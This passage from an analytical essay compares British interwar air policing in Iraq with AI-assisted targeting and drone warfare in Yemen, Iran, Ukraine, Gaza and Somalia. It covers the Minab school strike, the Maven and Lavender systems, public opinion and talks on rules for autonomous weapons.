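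But the deaths continued after the government declared victory. *Latest Pentagon casualty report for Middle East operations against Iran* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's casualty system showed 21 dead and 865 injured by 19 October. *U.S. Has Suffered More Casualties In Iran* (Turse, 2026) found that there had been more American casualties since the official end of the operation than during it. Counting only the bombing phase makes the war look safer for Americans than it was.

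Drones flew many of the risky missions that pilots would once have flown. Most of the aircraft the United States lost in the first phase had no crew, and CSIS says commanders were much more willing to risk these. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reports that by early December the Americans had lost 69 drones, including about a quarter of their Reapers, large remotely piloted aircraft used for surveillance and strikes. In Yemen the Houthis had shot down at least seven Reapers in seven weeks. Nobody died in those losses, but each Reaper cost about $30 million (Fortune, 2025).

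The best evidence that protecting crews removes a restraint on using force comes from Yemen. The navy lost two fighters in accidents, which injured a crew member. American officials also told *The New York Times* that Houthi fire had nearly brought down several F-16 and F-35 jets, and that this danger was among the reasons President Trump stopped the campaign. If every aircraft had been a drone, Trump would have had one less reason to stop.

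### Ukraine, where both sides have drones

Machines protect soldiers much less when the enemy also has machines. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade sent drones and remotely controlled ground vehicles instead of soldiers to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv.

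Both armies still lost enormous numbers of men. President Zelensky said in February 2025 that more than 46,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died since the invasion, and outside estimates were higher. Drones caused many of these deaths. They let each side watch and attack the roads behind the other's front line, which made it very dangerous to bring up food and ammunition or carry away the wounded. Ukraine gave some of these jobs to ground robots, but it still needed infantry to hold trenches, where drones attacked them.

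The two sides also kept finding ways to defeat each other's drones. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video feed, failed to reach their targets. Radio jamming was a common cause. Both armies responded with drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, and with software that keeps a drone on course after it loses contact. Troops then hung nets over their supply roads to catch the drones. A new device might work well for a few months before the enemy learned to counter it.

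Even with these failures, drones remained cheap. If a drone costs $500 and 60 to 80 per cent fail, each one that arrives costs between $1,250 and $2,500, far less than most guided missiles. The war in Ukraine therefore supports the forecast about price but is strong evidence against the forecast about casualties, at least in a war between two armies that can both afford the technology.

Iran and the Houthis could not match American aircraft, so they attacked other targets. CSIS notes that Iran's strikes on American bases were precise, with no random craters from misses. The Americans and their partners intercepted up to 90 per cent of the missiles and drones, but Iran launched thousands, so many still got through. Iran also threatened the tankers that carry Gulf oil, which let it impose costs on American drivers far from the fighting.

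### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar and written intelligence on one screen and proposes targets. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that it helped choose the weapons. According to a *Washington Post* report that Rudaw cites, adding such language models raised Maven's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000.

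American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that operators had very little time to review the intelligence on each target and that mistakes were bound to follow. The Pentagon has not said how much time they had. The strikes averaged about one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared part of the list before the war.

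Commanders could have had targets reviewed carefully at this speed if they had assigned enough people. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Reviewing 5,000 targets in the same time would take about 310 people. The American military could find that many, so the shortage of time Feldstein describes was partly a staffing decision.

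### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts are somewhat higher. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

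News organisations disagree about how far AI was responsible. The Decoder cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, though its headline goes further than the findings. Officials told Bloomberg that old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for failing to update the information.

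Both accounts can be true, because software working from an old record that listed the building as a military target would recommend striking it, and a person checking the recommendation against the same record would approve it. Semafor makes the second point, that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Human approval protects civilians only if the person has time to look for new information or already knows something the software doesn't. The RAF had a similar problem when an informer gave the wrong name for a house that its maps located correctly.

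Officials have said little about the cause. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that a human always makes the final decision about "what to strike, what not to strike, and when to strike" (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed this was true at Minab. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first accused Iran of firing missiles from schools. In July, members of Congress demanded the results of the Pentagon's inquiry (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

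The mistake at Minab became known because so many children died in one place. It does not give an error rate for the 13,000 targets, because nobody outside the military has checked the rest. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", since otherwise a military cannot know whether its tools are helping. GZERO Media, however, warns that people now blame AI for mistakes even when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

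### Gaza and Somalia

The most specific claims about error rates and review times come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, which rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

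If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and nobody has published the sample, so the numbers are uncertain, but several people with direct experience gave similar accounts.

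Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the later system, sent AI software to Somalia in December 2017 to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays figures from Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, for the periods before and after the software was introduced.

| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
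|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

After the AI system Maven arrived in Somalia, deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. AI may not have caused either increase, because Trump had declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, which loosened the rules for strikes. The Pentagon also rarely reveals which strikes involved AI. Still, the figures are evidence against the claim that better targeting software by itself reduces civilian deaths.

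Targeting software can identify an object correctly and still help kill the wrong people. In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Maven's detection was correct, but it did not show why the men were there. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

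### Whether voters object

Researchers have tested whether low casualties make force more popular by giving people different versions of a news story about a possible military operation. Each participant reads a randomly chosen version, in which the operation involves drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, so any difference in average support should be due to the weapon. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran a series of these experiments with Americans for their book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They found that drones did affect support, but in a more complicated way than critics had assumed when they warned that drones would make it easy to win public support for war.

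Michael Horowitz found a clearer effect for autonomous weapons in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Many Americans opposed these weapons when he asked about them in isolation. They were much more willing to use them when he said they would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when he said other countries were doing so. A government considering autonomous weapons would probably make both arguments, so general polls may exaggerate the opposition it would face.

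These experiments measure how people react to a short description, usually of something that has not happened. Polls on the Iran war show public opinion during several months of real fighting. In June most Americans thought the war had not been worth the costs and suspected that it had not stopped Iran's nuclear programme, according to CBS News (2026). A July poll reported in Gulf News' *US poll finds little support for Iran war* (2026) also found that most thought the war was not worth fighting, and that many wanted the government to prioritise lower petrol prices. By September half of Americans expected the war to last at least another year, according to YouGov's *Half of Americans expect the Iran war to continue* (2026).

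Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, and RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) names the war as one of the issues responsible. O'Connor writes that Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged the war's likely effect on the election. Voters therefore punished a government for a war in which few Americans had died. This is good evidence that low casualties don't remove the political consequences of war altogether, because people also care about prices and whether a war is making progress.

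It is weaker evidence that voters can prevent such a war. Voters turned against the war after it had started, and their disapproval did not end it. They might have turned against it sooner and more strongly if thousands of Americans had died. They had much less time to notice the Yemen campaign, which ended after seven weeks with no American combat deaths.

### What the bombing achieved

In Yemen, the United States wanted to restore freedom of navigation in the Red Sea and deter further attacks. In early May 2025, with Oman mediating, it agreed to stop bombing if the Houthis stopped attacking American ships. The agreement did not protect Israel or other countries' merchant ships. The Houthis kept firing missiles at Israel and, within two weeks, announced a blockade of the port of Haifa. In July they sank two Greek-operated cargo ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, killing several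 sailors.

The United States got a limited promise from the Houthis, and the bombing was only one possible reason for it. JINSA points to a drop in attacks on civilian shipping before the agreement as a sign that the bombing may have helped. But the last recorded attempt on a merchant ship had come in December 2024, three months before the campaign, and a ceasefire in Gaza had since removed the Houthis' stated reason for such attacks. Two Iranian officials also told *The New York Times* that Tehran had persuaded the Houthis to stop firing at American ships because Iran was negotiating with Washington.

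American intelligence officials thought the air campaign had weakened the Houthis somewhat but that the group could easily recover. The Houthis had already survived years of Saudi bombing, and the Yemeni groups opposing them were too divided to launch a joint ground attack while they were weakened. ACLED, which records armed conflict, counted 774 American airstrike events in Yemen between January 2024 and May 2025, with at least 550 victims.

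The Iran war did far more damage and has also failed to produce a settlement. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 per cent after the first days. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) said that American forces had met their objectives in 38 days and that Iran had agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil. But Khamenei's son took over, and by late November Iran was again attacking American forces and had effectively closed the strait. In early December the fighting there was the heaviest since the summer.

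In July, Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. Maven could find targets quickly, but destroying them didn't make Iran's leaders accept American terms. Feldstein thinks American leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. Commanders had made a similar mistake in Yemen, where, according to *The New York Times*, they measured success by the number of bombs dropped.

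The forecasters might answer that the AI of 2026 only helped with targeting, and that much stronger systems could also disarm an opponent completely. But that would be physical control, and Iran shows how difficult it is. A country that loses most of its missiles can still frighten away oil tankers with the few it has left.

Research on American drone strikes in Pakistan, most of which the CIA carried out between 2008 and 2014, has reached conflicting results. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found in 2016 that militants made fewer and less deadly attacks in places and weeks with drone strikes. The strikes may have disrupted them, but the CIA did not choose its times and places at random, so the difference may have had another cause. Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter tried to solve this problem in *Gone with the Wind* (2023) by comparing otherwise similar periods with different wind conditions,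 since strong winds make drone strikes less likely. They found that strikes increased terrorism.

Mahmood and Jetter's method accounts better for the CIA's choice of when to strike, provided that wind doesn't also affect terrorists directly. Their result doesn't rule out a brief local disruption of the kind Johnston and Sarbahi found. The strikes were mainly meant to kill militants, not to make them accept terms, so they are better evidence of whether force creates new enemies than of whether it can coerce existing ones.

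### Rules on human control

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Russia used the need for consensus to block formal talks all week. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

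Early on 21 November the countries agreed to keep working on an "instrument", which might or might not be binding, and to have experts report in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed the subject in Shenzhen the same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first applied this to "any military decisions" but then said that AI must not act alone in "major military actions", which would leave open whether it could do so in smaller ones. In China's account, AI should stay "always under human control", according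 to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

Even a strict version of the agreement would probably have permitted the attack on the school at Minab, if Cooper and Petraeus are right that a person made the final decision. The law of war already goes further, requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) examines this duty for targets that AI helps to select. At Minab, verification would have meant comparing a recent satellite photograph with an old one.

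## Where the comparison with air policing holds and where it fails

American air force officers were already studying air policing as a precedent in 1948, long before anyone compared it with AI. Several took the RAF's account of its own success at face value and so overlooked how much of the work soldiers and officials had done.

### A model for the US Air Force

In 1948 Colonel Raymond Sleeper attended a briefing where the US Air Force told State Department officials about its plans to destroy Soviet cities. George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two of the department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, objected strongly. Sleeper began looking for other ways to use American air power against the Soviet government, and took up the British idea of air control. *Project Control* (Dean 1984) describes the study Sleeper led in 1953 and 1954, with help from more than 100 student officers. The study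 proposed to persuade Soviet leaders by flying over their territory, then to pressure them with atomic attacks aimed mainly at military targets, and finally to help administer the country.

Sleeper's group recognised that this plan required a large American lead in atomic weapons. They assumed the lead would last until at least 1957, and thought coercion would stop working once the Soviet Union caught up. At the end of March 1954 the air force also asked for ideas about the war in Indochina. Sleeper's teams had spent months on air control, but they thought this war needed men on the ground. Within twelve days they recommended independence from France and local guerrilla forces who would travel by helicopter, with aircraft in support.

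Dean was himself an advocate. According to Corum, he argued in 1983 that the United States could use methods similar to Britain's to avoid sending ground troops to the Third World. In *The Air Force Role in Low-Intensity Conflict* (1986), Dean wrote that the British strategy had "rejected ground force operations". Yet the same chapter gives an official British definition from about 1933 in which ground forces usually supplemented the aircraft, and it describes how troops in Somaliland blocked the Mullah's retreat and dealt with his men.

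The idea became more attractive after the 1991 Gulf War. Parsons observed in *British Air Control* that the war had led some enthusiasts to overstate what air power could do. In *Doctrinal Frontiers*, Builder (1995) argued that the RAF had done "the lion's share" of Britain's policing, and asked whether air and space power alone could do the same for the United States. He took his history from James Parton, who wrongly wrote that Britain held mandates over Lebanon, the Hejaz and Yemen. Parton also put the cost of suppressing the 1920 revolt at £1 million, although the garrison in Iraq was costing more than £2 million a month.

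Builder understood policing better than he understood the history. He pointed out that police react to violations, and that nobody expects to win a war against crime. He also listed what aircraft still couldn't do well: return fire against a single gun without observers on the ground, stop helicopters that landed when detected, control riots, and deliver and collect a squad of people anywhere in the world. With the last item he conceded much of the argument, because an air force that has to deliver a squad isn't doing the job by itself.

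In 2009 Rundquist cited the RAF when he proposed that aircraft make up for the American brigades then leaving Iraq. But Iraq had by then trained about 235,000 soldiers and 298,000 police and border guards, so even with air power in the lead, his plan depended on more than half a million people on the ground. The idea still has supporters, and *Control without occupation*, a 2016 King's College London thesis, presents air control as a "missed lesson" for irregular wars.

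### A one-sided record

Corum argued against the American enthusiasts that the system they described "never really existed", because Britain met every serious challenge with sizeable ground forces as well as aircraft. He blames the RAF's publicity for the mistake. In 1922 an RAF officer wrote that nobody was suggesting aircraft alone could garrison a country, but by 1929 Trenchard was proposing to replace six battalions of the King's African Rifles with aeroplanes. Critical assessments circulated mostly inside the government and the services. The RAF put its own version into journals and newspapers, and Basil Liddell Hart, the military correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph*, accepted that version completely.

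The one-sided account may have hurt the RAF too. Although the RAF had supported troops in the colonies for twenty years, it entered the Second World War unable to support soldiers effectively on the battlefield and had to work out the methods from scratch.

People assessing military AI face a similar problem with sources. The estimate of how much planning time Palantir's software saves comes from the company's technology chief, and the claim that the Iran campaign succeeded comes from the White House. Both may be partly right, as the RAF was, but neither has a reason to mention what went wrong.

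Unlike the American officers, Satia argues that drones will fail for the same political reasons that air control failed, and that the memory of British bombing makes failure even more likely. But she judges air control mainly by whether it won people over and stopped insurgency. Britain also wanted to keep Faisal in power, and air control achieved that for years, so a history that considers only resentment can be as selective as an airman's tally of surrenders.

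Gray (2011), in *RAF Air Policing over Iraq*, warns against shallow parallels of both kinds. He recommends the historian Michael Howard's advice to study many cases, at least one of them in depth from letters and original files, and to learn the context. In the 1920s that context included a nearly exhausted treasury and an air force fighting to survive. Gray thinks the real dispute then was whether an airman should be in charge, and that later writers mistook this for a claim that aircraft could manage alone. He also complains that people who condemn the RAF's bombing forget how much damage artillery did.

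### What better machines would change

Some of the limits on air policing came from the aircraft of the day, and better machines would remove them. Others came from trying to coerce people at a distance, or from the politics of the empire.

| Limit on air policing | Main source | What better machines would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs missed their targets | The aircraft | Largely solve it |
| Crews attacked the wrong people | The aircraft and poor information | Solve the navigation, but not the information |
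| People hid and moved by night | The aircraft and people's ability to adapt | Help until people adapt again |
| People couldn't meet the government's demands | Coercion | Nothing |
| People doubted that the bombing would stop | Coercion | Possibly make it worse |
| Grievances over land, water and self-rule remained | Colonial politics | Nothing by themselves |
| Aircraft couldn't search, arrest or govern | The aircraft | Solve it only if machines can work among people |

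Accuracy has improved the most. The missiles at Minab hit the building that American planners had chosen, which turned out to be a school. Better aim makes wrong information more dangerous, because the weapon reliably hits the chosen building even when planners have misidentified it.

People will also keep adapting. Corum describes tribes that dug air-raid shelters, and Kurds who posted observers and sent up smoke to warn villages that aircraft were coming. Satia reports that people have hidden from American drones under wool blankets, and some used cheap software to intercept the drones' video. Both armies in Ukraine have been adapting in similar ways, but much faster and with more money.

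At Samawah, the sheikhs couldn't meet the government's demands because they couldn't make their tribes obey. No improvement in the weapon would have changed that, though a precise one could have hit a sheikh's house without harming his neighbours.

Colonial politics made air policing easier as well as less effective. The people being bombed had no vote in Britain and hardly any way to reach its newspapers. A government that bombs people who have phones can't count on them going unheard, and the world quickly learned of the children killed at Minab. But publicity doesn't guarantee an official answer, since the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

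### The work that aircraft left to people

The greatest difference between air policing and the AI forecasts is in who does the work on the ground. The RAF could punish people in Iraq because intelligence officers lived among them, levies and police moved in afterwards, and officials decided what to demand. Some forecasters expect AI to do this work as well. If they are right, the main reason aircraft needed soldiers would disappear, and the interwar record would be a poor guide to what follows.

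Admiral Beatty gave a good example of such work in the 1930 debate in Hansard, when Trenchard suggested that aircraft might take over patrols in the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. The navy was there mainly to stop the trade in slaves and arms, which meant stopping, boarding and searching sailing boats called dhows and towing the guilty ones into port. Many dhows flew the French, Italian or Persian flag, so attacking an innocent one could cause an international incident. A warship could run alongside a dhow and force it to stop, but a dhow's crew could wreck a flying boat by deliberately steering badly. Trenchard's reply addressed only Beatty's separate complaint about the weather.

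A modern drone could find the dhow, follow it for hours and threaten to sink it, but somebody would still have to look in the hold. To replace the people who made air policing work, machines would have to search boats and houses, hold ground, arrest suspects, collect taxes and judge disputes.

Drones in Ukraine can make a road almost impossible to use, which is a far more effective version of the RAF's inverted blockade. But Ukraine still needed infantry to hold its trenches. Keeping everyone off a piece of land is also much easier than governing it. A government usually wants people to keep farming, trading and paying taxes there, so it has to let most people pass and stop only a few.

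To arrest a man, a machine has to get into his house, tell him apart from his brother and take him away alive while he resists. Frightened people may surrender to a machine, but a man in hiding probably won't. Arresting him is much harder than helping people find targets for attack, as AI did in Gaza, Iran and Syria. At Barisha, American forces attacked farm labourers whom a patrol could have stopped and asked where they were going.

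This suggests a danger in automating only part of the work. If a government can find and kill suspects by machine but needs police officers to arrest them, killing them becomes easier than arresting them. The RAF was in a similar position, since it could destroy a sheikh's house at a few hours' notice but couldn't bring him to court.

Computers already do much of the work of collecting taxes where employers and banks report what people earn. Today a drone could probably count the sheep around Samawah, and software could calculate the tax, but neither could collect it from an owner who had no bank account and refused to hand over an animal. Even with an accurate count, officials wouldn't have learned why the people there were so poor unless someone thought to investigate.

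AI may be more useful for judging disputes. An AI that spoke the local language could hear thousands of complaints like the one over water at Samawah, compare them with land records and maps, and take no bribes. But both sides would have to accept its judgment, or somebody would have to enforce it. AI already drafts legal justifications for air strikes, but Minab shows that these are of little use when the record behind them is out of date.

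On this evidence, AI is much closer to replacing the intelligence analyst and the clerk than the constable. The people who remain could still refuse orders, a restraint that some forecasters expect to disappear. Drones have so far moved many people away from danger without eliminating their jobs. In 2014, Satia found that nearly 200 people supported a single patrol by a Predator or Reaper drone. Smaller drones need far fewer people, but the army of millions that Dario Amodei describes could exist only if software did nearly all of this work.

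Machines may learn to do the rest, and nothing that happened in the 1920s can show that they won't. But the order in which they learn matters. A government whose machines can punish before they can govern would face the temptation Sluglett described in Iraq, where bombing was quicker than finding out what was wrong. A government with cheap and competent AI officials might escape it if it wanted to understand people's grievances, because investigating them would no longer take up a scarce official for several weeks, as it did when British officers travelled on horseback.

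### Opponents with the same machines

The RAF had almost no rivals in the air over Iraq, and Sheikh Mahmud couldn't bomb Baghdad. A government using AI against another country is unlikely to be so safe from retaliation for long, because drones and open AI models have spread quickly.

Even in the 1920s, better-armed opponents could make a war difficult for a side with a stronger air force. Corum describes how Abd el-Krim's forces in Morocco, who had artillery captured from Spain, drove the French back in 1925. Ten French squadrons flew 1,759 combat sorties in July, but the French army still struggled to hold its defensive line.

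For a conflict between two countries that can both buy drones, Ukraine is therefore a much better guide than Iraq under the mandate. Air policing becomes relevant again if, as some forecasters expect, one country gets so far ahead that others can't counter it. Sleeper's group understood that such a lead can end, and wanted to use America's atomic advantage while it lasted. That is a reason to worry about how a government might behave if it believed its lead in AI was temporary.

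### Cities and citizens

Lord Thomson told the House of Lords in 1930 that the men responsible for the RAF had "never claimed" they could keep order in great cities, or even in the small cities of Palestine. Sixty-five years later, Builder still counted street violence among the problems that air power couldn't solve, and hoped that non-lethal weapons might help.

The Iraqi government intended to use air control on its own people. *Air Control Over the Tribes* was written for hard-to-reach areas where people lived as nomads or in scattered villages. Automated surveillance is much easier in a city full of cameras, telephones and payment records than in the countryside, where a shepherd may have none of these. AI could therefore be most useful to a government where aircraft were least useful, and the failure of air control in Palestine is no evidence that AI would fail in those places.

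Even if the government can watch a crowd, it still has to send people or machines into the street to disperse it. It can't bomb its own capital without destroying the homes and businesses it depends on for revenue, so it would more likely arrest the organisers beforehand or cut off their money. Like air policing, these methods are meant to let a government rule people without their consent, but they otherwise have little in common with it.

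### Following one person

Drone crews may study one man's movements for weeks, but aircrews in the 1920s could rarely pick out an individual. Lord Lloyd recalled that when Turkish aeroplanes hunted his party near Maan during the First World War, the men took down their tents and scattered, and the aircraft passed overhead without seeing them.

This could remove one of the worst features of air policing, the punishment of a whole village for what a few men had done. It could also make coercion work better, because a man can decide to stop raiding, whereas the sheikhs at Samawah couldn't decide for their tribes. But a government that punishes only the guilty man loses the help of his frightened neighbours, such as the sections that turned fugitives back during Pink's War.

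Following a man doesn't establish what he has done. Satia describes American "signature strikes", in which crews attacked people because their behaviour looked suspicious, such as when several men of military age gathered. The Obama administration also counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants. The Frontier rule against gatherings of ten worked similarly. Officials might keep such rules even if cameras that can recognise every face made them unnecessary, because it is easier to establish that a man was present than that he was guilty.

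### How much one case can support

Britain carried out many air operations, but they came from one government, one air force and one period. The same officers planned many of them, and tribes heard what had happened to their neighbours, so a hundred such operations provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated campaigns would.

One case is enough to disprove a universal claim, such as that a cheap weapon always reduces total deaths or that air power never needs troops. It can also reveal a danger people might miss, such as officials bombing a district instead of governing it. It can't show how likely that danger is with AI, because nobody knows how typical Iraq in the 1920s was.

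French rule in Syria is one useful comparison, because France had similar aircraft but a different colonial government. Corum reports that General Weygand asked for more squadrons there so he could withdraw ground troops. When 40,000 tribesmen joined the Druze revolt in 1925, France rushed in 30,000 soldiers. The need for troops was evidently not peculiar to British rule. *Lessons Unlearned*, an Armed Forces Journal review of Corum and Wray Johnson's wider survey of small wars, reports that campaigns by air alone were generally ineffective, though the survey relied almost entirely on other historians' work.

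The no-fly zones over Iraq between 1991 and 2003 were a later test of coercion from the air, with modern aircraft and no colonial administration. Rundquist considers them a cheap success at containing Saddam Hussein. They limited what he could do to his neighbours, but he went on ruling most of Iraq until a far larger operation, the 2003 ground invasion, removed him.

None of these cases can test the automation of police and officials. To test it, researchers would need to compare districts before and after a government replaced people with machines, and count arrests, deaths and wrongful punishments as well as money saved. The interwar comparison would be much weaker if a government held a hostile district for several years with machines and only a handful of people, without killing more of the inhabitants or having to subdue them again every year or two.
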